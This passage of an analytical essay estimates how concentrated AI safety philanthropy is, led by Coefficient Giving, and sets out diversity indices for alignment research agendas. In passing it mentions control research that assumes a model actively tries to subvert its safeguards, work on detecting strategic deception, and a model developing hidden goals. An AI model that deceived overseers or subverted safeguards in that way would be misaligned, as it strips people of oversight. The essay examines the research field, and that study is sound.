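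One estimate from Coefficient is hard to reconcile with the figures above. Coefficient says philanthropy spent about $9 billion to $15 billion on climate in 2023, roughly 20 times as much as on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. Even the wide count of Coefficient's own giving, $168 million, would be only 22 to 37 percent of that total. Coefficient was probably using a broader category that includes policy work, and may have counted private donors whose grants are not on any public list. If so, tables made from public records overstate Coefficient's share.

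### 2025 and 2026

The *AI safety funder bulletin* has the most complete table for recent years, and its compiler describes the numbers as best guesses from public information. The version below uses Coefficient's own figure of $351 million for its 2025 funding instead of the bulletin's $400 million. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and LTFF, it repeats the 2025 figures for 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
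|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| SFF | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| LTFF | $3M | $3M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M |
| Total | $505M | $1,793M |
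| Coefficient's share | 70% | 56% |
| Effective number of funders | 2.0 | 2.7 |

If we use the $400 million figure for Coefficient, its 2025 share is 72 percent and the effective number of funders is 1.8. The two sources differ by $49 million on the largest funder, but this hardly changes the conclusion.

The 2025 column is not directly comparable with McAleese's for 2024, because he counted research to reduce risks from advanced AI, while the $351 million includes security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient's technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Using $157 million for Coefficient in the 2025 column gives it a 50 percent share and the column an effective number of 3.2. Coefficient's share of technical funding was probably higher, because the other rows still contain policy and training grants. These data are not enough to tell whether philanthropy became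 more or less concentrated between the two years.

For 2026, the apparent fall in concentration depends mainly on Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The estimate for Longview is double the rise in its website total during the first half of the year, from $89 million to $266 million. The Foundation had announced $130 million in grants by mid-2026 and plans to give away $1 billion across all causes, from which the compiler estimated $250 million for AI safety. Its work on "AI resilience" also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the money is for alignment. If Longview moves no more money after June and the Foundation stops at $130 million, Coefficient's share in 2026 is 67 percent and the effective number is 2.1, much like 2025.

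Spreading multi-year grants over the years they cover lowers Coefficient's share instead. Using the invented figure of $725 million for Coefficient reduces its 2026 share from 56 to 48 percent, although other funders' figures would shrink too because they also make multi-year grants.

A larger change may be coming from people who have become rich through AI. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that this wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what philanthropists intend to spend, much of it at first on making the transition to advanced AI go well. Coefficient says it is planning for a wave of new funding, but that the amount and timing are unclear. This money has been neither paid nor pledged, so it does not belong in the table. When it arrives, analysts will have to decide whether to count gifts from one lab's employees as one source or many, since a fall in the lab's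 value would shrink all of them.

### Adding governments and the labs' own spending

The labs do not publish what they spend on safety, so McAleese estimated what it would cost to run their safety teams as non-profits. He multiplied the size of each team by its typical salary, then doubled the result to cover benefits, offices, computing and other costs. He chose to double it after finding from tax returns that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the research institute MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood. His estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller London company, was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

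Replacing McAleese's multiplier with Redwood's would raise his figure from $32 million to $53 million. McAleese thinks his own figure is probably too low, since companies such as OpenAI are likely to spend much more on computing than non-profits. He put the full cost of one employee at about $600,000 for OpenAI and Anthropic. Salaries have since risen, and Coefficient says that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions a year doing safety work at the big companies.

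The headcounts from the previous section can bring this up to date. McAleese's 2022 count had 55 safety researchers at three labs. At $600,000 each, they cost $33 million, close to his separate estimate. For 2025, we can use either his count of 85 people or the 373 that Glass.ai found in early 2026 under a much wider definition. The table's $20 million for the British government in 2025 is only a placeholder. The government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and one of McAleese's readers, unsure how many years the money was meant to cover, entered $20 million for one year.

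| Year and assumption about lab staff | Labs' spending | Coefficient's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: 55 people at $600,000 | $33M | 37% | 4.3 |
| 2025: 85 people at $600,000 | $51M | 61% | 2.5 |
| 2025: 85 people at $2 million | $170M | 51% | 3.4 |
| 2025: 373 people at $600,000 | $224M | 47% | 3.8 |
| 2025: 373 people at $2 million | $746M | 28% | 5.1 |

(The rows with 373 people give Anthropic 119 of them and divide the rest equally between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.)

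Coefficient is the largest single funder in every row, even the last, where each of the three labs spends around $250 million. But its lead is much smaller there, and the four largest funders together provide 86 percent of the money. Alignment research can therefore depend heavily on a few funders even when Coefficient's share is low.

The first two rows use the same method and cost per person, but the philanthropic figures for 2025 have a wider scope than those for 2022. The fall in the effective number from 4.3 to 2.5 therefore doesn't establish a trend. Using only Coefficient's $157 million for technical safety in the second row gives 4.6, slightly higher than in 2022.

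None of these rows includes post-training staff. If the 500 people who do iterative alignment all worked at the three labs and cost $600,000 each, adding them to McAleese's 85 would bring the labs' spending to $351 million, which happens to equal Coefficient's commitments that year.

Government money is also uncertain, though it matters less. Raising the placeholder for it from $20 million to $100 million lowers Coefficient's share in the second row from 61 to 54 percent. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, let each of eight scientists allocate up to £50 million, but only part of their work concerns AI, and they may allocate less than the maximum.

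University spending is the hardest to estimate. McAleese estimated that academics outside the usual AI safety funders contributed between $220,000 and $64 million a year, and settled on about $1 million. He mentions another estimate that academia contributes about as much as the whole effective altruism movement, the charitable community from which many AI safety donors come. That estimate is high because universities do so much work on related topics, such as transparency and robustness, that even a heavily discounted fraction is large. His own figure is lower because he thinks most of the academic groups he lists, including CHAI in Berkeley, already get their money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. To avoid counting that money twice, a university's entry should include only what its researchers spend on alignment from other sources.

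### Counting donors or grantmakers

All the tables above treat Coefficient as one funder. Berger writes that it is becoming less accurate to think of it as a single funder that makes decisions from the top, because its resources increasingly come from partners with different causes and preferences. Its approval process is also fairly decentralised, since a typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

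Counting donors rather than organisations raises the effective number for 2025 from 2.0 to 3.0, with Good Ventures providing 56 percent of philanthropic funding, under two assumptions. The first is that a fifth of Coefficient's $351 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, in line with its giving as a whole. The second is that 20 people gave equal shares of that fifth, since Coefficient says it advises more than 20 individual donors who give significant amounts to AI safety. The true effect could be smaller, because a few of the 20 may give most of the money.

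If the worry is that a donor may lose a fortune or change their mind, the analyst should count by donor and group SFF, Lightspeed and part of Lightcone Commons under Tallinn. If the worry is that one group of advisers may overlook good projects, it is better to count by adviser and keep the money that Coefficient directs for other donors in Coefficient's row.

Good Ventures' preferences also limit what Coefficient can fund, no matter how many grantmakers Coefficient employs. Coefficient says it sometimes finds excellent opportunities that Good Ventures declines to fund, such as some conservative groups that work on AI policy.

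### How much of a grantee's budget comes from one funder

An organisation's dependence on a funder is the funder's yearly payment divided by the organisation's yearly spending. It can be high even if the funder's share of the field is low. A safety team inside a lab is the extreme case, because all of its money comes from one company.

Coefficient acknowledges that it and Good Ventures are "currently a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", and argues that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it says it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety work more productive, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work. It also says it can offer other donors opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. Coefficient is looking for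 donors, so it has a reason to make this case strongly, but admitting that it was slow goes against its own interest.

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. If such an organisation has $4 million from other donors, it will accept at most about $4 million from Good Ventures, and each further dollar from other donors lets it accept another from Good Ventures. Coefficient calls this an implicit match. Because of it, new donors dilute Coefficient's share of the field less than they otherwise would. An extra $50 million from others in 2025 would have lowered that share from 70 to 63 percent without matching, but only to 66 percent if Good Ventures had matched every dollar.

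These targets can't all have been met in 2025, at least within the philanthropic total. Coefficient's share of the $505 million was 70 percent, so at least about 39 percent of the money must have gone to organisations that get most of their funding from Coefficient. The figure is that low only if those organisations were funded entirely by Coefficient and the other 61 percent of the money went to organisations that took exactly half of theirs from it, which would account for about 30 points of its share. The calculation ignores income from outside the table, such as government contracts, and treats commitments as spending, so real dependence may be lower.

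A list of funders shows little about how much an organisation depends on each one unless it includes the amounts. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its principal supporters for 2025. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site, has a copy of a Coefficient grant record that shows $28,675,000 for FAR.AI over three years, dated September 2025. Assuming the announced total includes that grant, Coefficient provided about 95 percent of it if the total was only just over $30 million, or 82 percent if it was $35 million. The other supporters may still have given useful sums.

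Grant records alone don't show what share of an organisation's spending a large funder covers, because the organisation may also be spending earlier grants or reserves. For an American non-profit, the analyst can take total spending from its tax return, as McAleese did for MIRI and Redwood, and divide the year's part of each large grant by it. For FAR.AI, the amount to compare with its budget is about $9.6 million, the yearly value of its grant.

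A large funder's support can also end suddenly. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, $4 million in April 2023. By late 2024 it was giving the center nothing, according to the forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, while SFF had given $1.1 million to the center and $1.6 million to its political arm. According to the same post, METR had not received money from Open Philanthropy recently either. METR was still one of the largest employers on McAleese's 2025 list, so some of the field's main organisations can operate without money from Open Philanthropy, its largest funder.

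Coefficient's new grant to Epoch is worth about $23 million a year, compared with less than $9 million a year over the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so it may depend on Coefficient about as much as before, but that money would now be much harder to replace.

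## Measuring differences in method

Counting papers, people or money by agenda treats any two agendas as completely different. The 2025 Shallow Review lists inoculation prompting and inference-time steering as separate agendas, with four listings each. In inoculation prompting, researchers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave in general. In inference-time steering, they adjust the model's internal activity or output probabilities while it runs, without changing its weights. The techniques are plainly different, but the reviewers give both the same theory of change, word for word, on the website pages *Inoculation prompting* and *Inference-time: Steering*. The theory is a list of assumptions, the first of which is that language models don't seem very dangerous.

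The repetition may be an accident of the site's design, since *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has the passage only once, as the general theory of change for iterative alignment. Still, an index calculated from names always counts two approaches here, as would someone who cares about technique, but someone who cares about why the work is supposed to make AI safe would count one.

A field's nominal diversity is the number of labels in it and how evenly research is spread across them. Its methodological diversity is how much the approaches differ in technique, evidence, assumptions and the failures they address. Measuring methodological diversity requires a figure for how different each pair of agendas is, in addition to the inputs for the earlier indices. The formulas are short, and nearly all of the difficulty is in getting that figure.

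### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007) argued in *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society* that diversity has three properties, each necessary but insufficient alone. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the field divides among them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another.

An ordinary effective number reflects variety and balance but not disparity. Twenty equally staffed interpretability agendas would score 20, even though they all study the inside of models. A field with 1,000 people in post-training and five proving theorems about agents would score only 1.01, although the two groups have almost nothing in common.

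Rao–Stirling diversity includes all three properties. The analyst gives each pair of agendas i and j a distance dᵢⱼ, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they have nothing in common, and calculates

RS = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

The result is the average distance between the agendas of two researchers drawn at random. If every distance between different agendas is 1, RS is the probability that the two researchers work on different agendas, which is 1 − H. The sum above counts each pair twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i). Some people count each pair once, which halves the result, so two studies are directly comparable only if they use the same convention. The *diverse* package for the statistical language R calculates Rao–Stirling diversity, the Herfindahl index and several other indices.

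Rao–Stirling diversity is hard to read for the same reason that H is. Ten equal and wholly distinct agendas score 0.90 and twenty score 0.95, so doubling the field adds only 0.05. Leinster and Cobbold's similarity-weighted effective number avoids this. It uses similarities, zᵢⱼ = 1 − dᵢⱼ, and at order 2 it is

D = 1 / (Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ zᵢⱼ)

Because the shares sum to 1, the double sum equals 1 − RS, so D is 1/(1 − RS). The two measures therefore contain the same information at order 2. If no two agendas resemble each other at all, only the terms where i and j are the same agenda remain, and D is 1/H.

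### Five agendas, four of them nearly alike

If five completely distinct agendas each have a fifth of the field, the double sum is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, and the effective number is 5.

Now suppose four of the five agendas have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and the fifth is unrelated to any of them. Every pair of shares multiplies to 0.04. Comparing each agenda with itself contributes 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 to the sum. The four similar agendas form 12 ordered pairs, which contribute 12 × 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.432. The fifth agenda's pairs with the other four contribute nothing. The sum is 0.632, so the effective number is 1/0.632, or about 1.6. Rao–Stirling diversity falls from 0.8 to 0.37.

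The effective number is below 2, even though the field seems to have two approaches, because four-fifths of the people use one of them. If the four were identical, the field would split into blocks of 80 and 20 percent, and the effective number would be 1.5.

| Similarity among the four | Effective number, order 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1.5 |

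Changes in similarity affect measured diversity most when similarity is low. Raising the similarity between agendas from 0 to 0.25 removes almost two agendas' worth of diversity, but raising it from 0.75 to 1 removes only a third of one. Ignoring a modest overlap between agendas therefore causes a larger error than confusing 0.8 with 0.9 for two closely related ones.

The same formula mostly solves the relabelling problem. In the lopsided portfolio from the first section, listing the 90-person agenda as three agendas of 30 raised the effective number from 3.6 to 9. If the analyst gives the three agendas a pairwise similarity of 0.9, the effective number is 3.8.

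Other orders are available too. Write (Zp)ᵢ for the average similarity between agenda i and a researcher drawn at random, which is Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ. Then

D(q) = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

and at order 1 the limit is exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln (Zp)ᵢ). The five-agenda field scores 1.8 at order 1. An agenda with a high (Zp)ᵢ resembles what most of the field does, so a small agenda can have a high value if it is a minor variation on a large one.

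### The Vendi Score

The measures above require a list of agendas. Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) avoids this by comparing individual items, such as papers. The user supplies a function k that scores the similarity of any two items and equals 1 when an item is compared with itself. For n papers, the scores form an n × n table, K. The Vendi Score is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n, and Friedman and Dieng interpret it as the effective number of unique elements in the sample. *VendiRL* (2025) applies the score to skills learned by reinforcement learning agents.

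The eigenvalues sum to 1 and act like the shares of independent themes. Treating each of the five agendas above as a single paper gives eigenvalues of 0.74, 0.20 and three of 0.02. The 0.74 reflects what the four similar papers have in common, the 0.20 comes from the unrelated paper, and the three small ones reflect the slight differences among the four. The entropy is 0.78 and the score is 2.2.

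This is higher than the 1.8 that Leinster and Cobbold's formula gives at the same order with the same similarities. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders, and at order 2 the example gives 1.7 rather than 1.6. The two families of measures are closely related, but their results aren't interchangeable, so a report should name the one it used. *Cousins* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of a sample, because low orders are sensitive to rare items. It recommends infinite order for detecting duplicates. That could be an easy check on a list like Arb's, which contains several papers twice.

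The Vendi Score requires a positive semidefinite similarity function, so a table of similarities can't have negative eigenvalues. This matters when people assign the similarities by judgement. If an expert judges that agenda A is 0.9 similar to B, that B is 0.9 similar to C, and that A and C have nothing in common, the table has a negative eigenvalue and the entropy is undefined. This failure is useful because the three judgements are also hard to believe together.

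### Distances from hand-coded attributes

The most transparent way to measure the distance between two agendas is to describe each by a few attributes and count how many they share. The attributes might be what the researchers need access to, what counts as evidence, or which failure they hope to prevent. Readers can see why two agendas came out close together, and they can dispute how a particular agenda was described.

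Arb's reviewers have already coded one set of attributes. For many agendas, they list which "orthodox" alignment problems the work might address, using 13 problems adapted from a 2023 list by the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad). According to the website's *Orthodox Problems* page, 29 agendas address the danger that a model's goals generalise wrongly to new situations, 26 address a superintelligence fooling its human supervisors, and 24 address the difficulty of specifying human values. These three problems account for 62 percent of the page's 128 pairings of an agenda with a problem. No agenda addresses the problem that a plan good enough to avert catastrophe may be too complex for people to check. The effective number of problems is 6.6.

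One can compute the similarity of two agendas from the lists by dividing the number of problems they share by the number that at least one of them addresses. Unlearning and chain-of-thought monitoring each list three problems and share two, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

Sparse coding has the same three problems as the agendas on synthetic training data and reinforcement learning safety, so its similarity to each is 1, while its similarity to reverse engineering is only 0.67. This is odd because sparse coding and reverse engineering both try to break a model's computation into understandable parts, whereas synthetic data researchers use AI to write training examples. Leo Gao also appears under both sparse coding and reverse engineering, and several sparse coding papers are about finding circuits, which is the purpose of reverse engineering. An analyst who relied on this attribute would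 group agendas by the dangers their supporters mention, and lists of those dangers are often broad enough to fit almost anything.

Hand-coding a handful of attributes gives only a coarse description of each agenda. The coders may share the field's blind spots, and researchers' descriptions of their aims can differ from the work they do. Hand-coding is also slow, though coding 74 agendas is a much smaller job than coding hundreds of papers.

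### Distances from text

A computer can estimate how alike two papers are from their wording. An embedding model converts each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is used as their similarity score. This method works for thousands of papers and does not require anyone to agree on categories.

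The best-known attempt to do this for alignment research is *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2022). They collected alignment writing from several media, including preprints and forum posts, because researchers were sharing ideas so fast and in so many places that newcomers found the field opaque. They embedded the articles with SPECTER, a model for scientific papers, reduced the vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP, and sorted the articles into five groups with k-means clustering. They labelled the groups agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models), AI governance and value alignment. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel.

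The map is good evidence that alignment writing included more than one conversation in 2022. It is weaker evidence of how many there were, because k-means always returns the number of clusters the analyst chooses. An effective number based on the five groups could never exceed 5, however varied the field became. A Vendi Score on the individual articles would not have this limit.

There is also no obvious successor for 2025 or 2026. Automated sorting worked badly for Arb's reviewers, but they say on the review's website that they are considering specialised embeddings and clustering. To measure change since 2022, one could remove governance work from Kirchner's collection, since Arb leaves it out, and then embed the rest and Arb's 2025 links with the same model. But the two teams searched in different ways, so a rise in diversity would be hard to interpret.

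Embeddings respond to topic and vocabulary more than to method. "Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models" and "Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes" are both about detecting bad behavior in a model, but the first monitors what the model writes while it reasons and the second monitors its internal activity. A flaw that ruins one method might not affect the other, yet a text comparison could easily put the two papers side by side. It could also separate two papers that share an idea, if a theorist and an engineer describe it in different jargon.

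The scale is also a problem, because papers in one field share so much vocabulary that even unrelated ones can have a fairly high cosine. If no two alignment papers score below 0.6, the double sum in the formula for D is at least 0.6, so D can't be more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7, even with a thousand agendas that have nothing in common. Five wholly distinct agendas of equal size would score about 1.5, the same as four identical ones and a fifth whose cosine with them is 0.

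Analysts usually correct for this by subtracting the background level and rescaling the result to run from 0 to 1. If the background level is 0.6, a score of 0.6 becomes 0 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.5. But the analyst has to choose the background level, and that choice largely determines the answer. One defensible choice is the average score of pairs of papers that human readers consider unrelated.

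### Distances from citations and authors

Papers that cite the same sources or share authors probably have something in common. Bibliographies are harder to fake than statements of aims, and comparing them can show that two agendas with different names draw on the same dozen papers.

CSET's Map of Science uses software to group the world's research literature into clusters by citation links. It draws on databases including Web of Science, arXiv and China National Knowledge Infrastructure, so it should cover Chinese work much better than a list that Western researchers compile from memory. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, CSET looked for clusters containing a substantial number of papers that its analysts thought relevant to robustness, interpretability or reward learning, so the selection still depended on human judgment. CSET warned that these areas do not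 cover all safety work.

Citations are a biased guide to method in three ways. New papers have had no time to collect citations, though their own reference lists are usable immediately. Citation databases omit most forum posts. People also cite work they disagree with, so a paper arguing that sparse coding fails will have nearly the same references as one arguing that it succeeds. Grouping those two papers together is right for some purposes, since both test the same technique, but it hides their disagreement, and a critic is the person most likely to notice when the technique fails.

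Shared authors are the easiest data to collect and the most misleading. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, appears in Arb's table under model diffing, lie detection and several other agendas. That may mean the agendas are similar, or only that he works on many topics. The table can also be wrong. Its entries for "other interpretability" and "pragmatic interpretability" begin with the same seven names, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neither man is an author of any of the three papers on the website's *Pragmatic interpretability* page, so someone probably copied one list into the other entry. That error would make the two agendas look nearly identical on an author-based measure of distance.

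### A precedent from AI research as a whole

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used text to study whether companies do a narrower range of AI research than universities. They fitted a topic model to the AI papers on arXiv. The model infers topics from words that tend to occur together and describes each paper as a mixture of those topics. They calculated several indices of thematic diversity from these mixtures, tracked diversity over time, and compared papers involving private companies with the rest.

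"A Narrowing of AI Research?" found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse than academic research, and more influential, judging by citations and collaborations. Company researchers specialised in deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other AI methods, on the social and ethical implications of AI, and on applications such as health.

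Klinger and colleagues had reasons to expect this. A company gains from putting its existing technology to more uses, but it can't capture most of the benefit of preserving an alternative. In one economic model they cite, individual researchers have strong incentives to add to the dominant technology even when society would be better off if some of them preserved an alternative. Both arguments seem to apply to alignment research, where a lab gets an immediate return from methods that improve the model it sells.

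The study is a good template because it applies one rule to both groups, which the headcounts of lab staff did not. Repeating it for alignment would require some changes. Arb lists only 53 outputs for the labs, and a small set of papers covers fewer topics than a large one even if its authors range just as widely. A fair comparison would use many random samples of 53 papers from everyone else. The analyst would also have to decide how to count joint papers, since treating every paper with a company author as company research credits the labs with some work that academics did. Finally, the comparison would cover only topics, and two papers on deception could use entirely different methods.

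### Sorting the 2025 list by target case

Arb's reviewers gave most agendas a "target case", which is how difficult a situation the work is meant for. Average-case work is meant for situations where alignment goes roughly as it has so far. At the other end, control researchers assume that the model is actively trying to subvert its safeguards. Pessimistic work lies between the two. The 772 listings in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety table break down by target case as follows.

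| Target case | Agendas | Listings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 25 | 327 | 42% |
| Pessimistic | 19 | 166 | 22% |
| Worst case | 18 | 175 | 23% |
| No label | 12 | 104 | 13% |

Among the 668 labelled listings, the effective number of target cases is 2.7 out of a possible 3. By this measure the field is fairly well spread. Slightly more listings target the pessimistic or worst case (341 in total) than the average case.

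The 104 unlabelled listings leave some room for error. If they all belong to the average case, its share is 56 percent and the effective number is 2.4. If they are divided to make the field as even as possible, the effective number is 2.9. *An Extended Rao-Stirling Diversity Index to Handle Missing Data* describes another R package, which finds similar upper and lower bounds for Rao–Stirling diversity. About half of the unlabelled listings come from five of the six multi-agent agendas, perhaps because a scale from a cooperative model to a hostile one doesn't suit work on how many AI systems affect one another.

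Average-case work has a larger share when measured by staff. By Arb's estimates, average-case agendas have 48 percent of FTEs at the low ends of the ranges and 41 percent at the high ends. These figures omit iterative alignment, which the reviewers also label average-case. Adding its 500 people raises the average-case share to 64 and 50 percent, and leaves worst-case work with 14 to 21 percent. The true worst-case share is a little higher, because two worst-case agendas, debate and agent foundations, have no staff estimate.

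### Sorting it by research approach

The reviewers also recorded a general approach for many agendas. Engineering means building something that works, behavioural research studies what models do, and cognitive research studies what goes on inside them. Arb Research uses both "behavioural" and "behaviorist science", and both "cognitive" and "cognitivist science", so the count below treats each pair as one label. It covers 27 agendas with 333 listings, mainly from the black-box and white-box sections. It includes only two of the twelve evaluation agendas and nothing from theory or multi-agent research, so it describes the more experimental part of the field.

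| Approach | Average | Pessimistic | Worst case | Varies or none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 71 |
| Behavioural only | 59 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Cognitive only | 0 | 25 | 45 | 3 | 73 |
| Two approaches | 59 | 27 | 22 | 5 | 113 |
| Total | 189 | 69 | 67 | 8 | 333 |

Splitting each listing in the "two approaches" row equally between its approaches gives engineering 37 percent, cognitive research 36 percent and behavioural research 27 percent. The effective number of approaches is 2.95 out of a possible 3, so the field looks almost perfectly balanced by approach. It looks noticeably lopsided by target case, where the effective number for the same agendas is only 2.3.

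Two groups of researchers can share one label and differ on the other, because approach describes what researchers do and target case describes the kind of AI they are preparing for. People who monitor a model's written reasoning and people who design control protocols both build systems to catch misbehaviour, but Arb labels monitoring average-case and control worst-case. Control researchers and agent foundations researchers both prepare for the worst case, but control researchers run experiments on current language models, while agent foundations researchers do mathematics and philosophy.

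The labels are also far from independent. All 11 agendas labelled only as engineering are for the average case, including *Weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)*. None of the six purely cognitive agendas is for the average case. The even spread across approaches therefore partly repeats the division between easier and harder cases. This could reflect how researchers think, since someone who expects a model to hide its intentions has a reason to look inside it. It could equally reflect a habit of the reviewers, who assigned both labels and may have associated interpretability with pessimism.

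### How the choice of attributes decides the result

Two of the 27 agendas have no single target case. The other 25 have 325 listings. The next table gives their similarity-weighted effective number under seven rules for when two listings count as alike.

| Listings count as alike if they have | Effective number, order 2 |
|---|---|
| nothing in common but being the same paper | 325 |
| the same agenda name | 15 |
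| the same approach and the same target case | 5.6 |
| the same approach | 3.0 |
| the same approach or target case, with half credit for each | 2.6 |
| the same target case | 2.3 |
| trained neural networks as their subject | 1.0 |

Each row is a correct calculation from the same papers. Someone can make the field look diverse by adding attributes until few agendas match on all of them, or make it look like a monoculture by picking an attribute that nearly everyone shares, such as studying neural networks. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell how the attributes were chosen.

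The last row is also reasonable to include, because it would be the most important one if future AI systems worked on quite different principles. An attribute is worth including if a difference in it would make one agenda likely to remain viable after a discovery that rules out another. By that test, what researchers treat as evidence matters more than where they work or publish.

The following precautions make the result harder to steer.

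1. Fix the attributes before calculating anything. Write down what the measure is for, choose perhaps four to six attributes that suit the purpose, and say how they combine. Publish this list with a date. If an attribute turns out to be unusable, report the result with and without it.
2. Have two people code the agendas separately, working from the papers rather than the agenda names. Raw agreement flatters them. With the mix of target cases in Arb's list, two coders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would agree 37 percent of the time, which is simply the Herfindahl index of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible. Coders who agree on 70 percent of agendas have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.37)/(1 − 0.37), or 0.52, which is mediocre.
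3. Choose some test pairs in advance. Most people in the field would say that sparse coding is closer to reverse engineering than to synthetic data. Arb's list of problems fails this test, and so do its two labels, since sparse coding shares a target case with synthetic data and not with reverse engineering. A distance that fails several such tests needs repair before anyone uses it.
4. Calculate the effective number with at least three distances, one from attributes, one from text and one from citations, and print them beside the plain count by name. They have different faults. Embeddings exaggerate shared vocabulary, citations exaggerate shared company, and hand-coding reflects the coders' view of the field.
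5. Publish the table of similarities. Anyone who thinks that two agendas deserve 0.4 rather than 0.8 can then change the entry and see whether the conclusion survives.

A comparison over time also needs the same embedding model and background level in every year. A new model can change every cosine at once, which would look like a sudden change in the field. If the effective number falls between two years under all three distances, the field has very probably narrowed. If it falls only under the text distance, researchers have more likely started using the same words.

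## Looking for shared causes of error

Two agendas can use different techniques, cite different papers and still fail for the same reason. One group may read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble while another analyzes its internal activity, but both assume that future AI systems will be much like today's language models. If those systems work on other principles, both methods may fail together. A measure of distance between agendas won't capture this shared risk unless the analyst includes assumptions among the attributes.

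Researchers can also make the same mistakes because they have the same funders, attend the same training programmes or test the same models. An analyst looking for shared causes of error therefore needs to know the assumptions behind the agendas and the connections between the people who work on them.

### Ten approaches that need one assumption

Suppose there are ten approaches to making AI safe, each has a 50% chance of failing, and only one has to succeed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

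Now suppose that all ten approaches depend on the same assumption, which has a 20 percent chance of being false. All ten fail whenever it is false, so the probability of total failure is at least 20 percent, about 200 times the earlier figure. Each approach's overall chance of failure can still be 50 percent, if it fails 37.5 percent of the time when the assumption is true, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5.

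| Number of approaches | All fail, if independent | All fail, if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

With the shared assumption, doubling the number of approaches from five to ten lowers the risk by only 0.6 percentage points, and an eleventh that needs the same assumption would lower it very little. An eleventh approach that doesn't need the assumption, and fails half the time for unrelated reasons, would cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent. Even if that approach failed 80 percent of the time, it would cut the risk to 16 percent, but a funder who judged each approach only by its own chance of success would turn it down.

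Having the approaches rely on different assumptions can also help. If five of the ten need one assumption and five need another, and each assumption independently has a 20 percent chance of being false, there is only about a 4 percent chance that all ten fail.

The 50 and 20 percent figures are invented, but the calculation applies to how companies now combine individually weak techniques. The combination is strong only if the techniques fail for different reasons.

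### Auditing what agendas need to be true

An audit of assumptions starts by listing what each agenda needs to be true. The theories of change in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* are a convenient source because they explain how each line of work is supposed to help. Supporters tend to leave out assumptions that seem obvious to them, so the analyst should also read the critiques listed in the review. An assumption belongs in the audit if its being false would keep the agenda from doing what its supporters hope.

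The entry for iterative alignment is the most explicit, with about twelve assumptions. They include that language models might scale to AGI, that training won't produce a model with hidden goals of its own, that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt, and that they will learn roughly human concepts. The last is that "maybe" a model's thoughts are translucent. If each of the twelve had a 90 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all were true would be only 28 percent. That figure is too low, because several would probably be true or false together and the work might still succeed without some of them.

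Most other entries need interpretation. Interpretability researchers rarely state their assumption that AI will keep running on the same computational substrate, linear algebra on graphics chips, but researchers on a small agenda called High-Actuation Spaces do. They expect that current ways of reading and steering a model's internal activity would not transfer to later systems that used something different, such as brain-like hardware.

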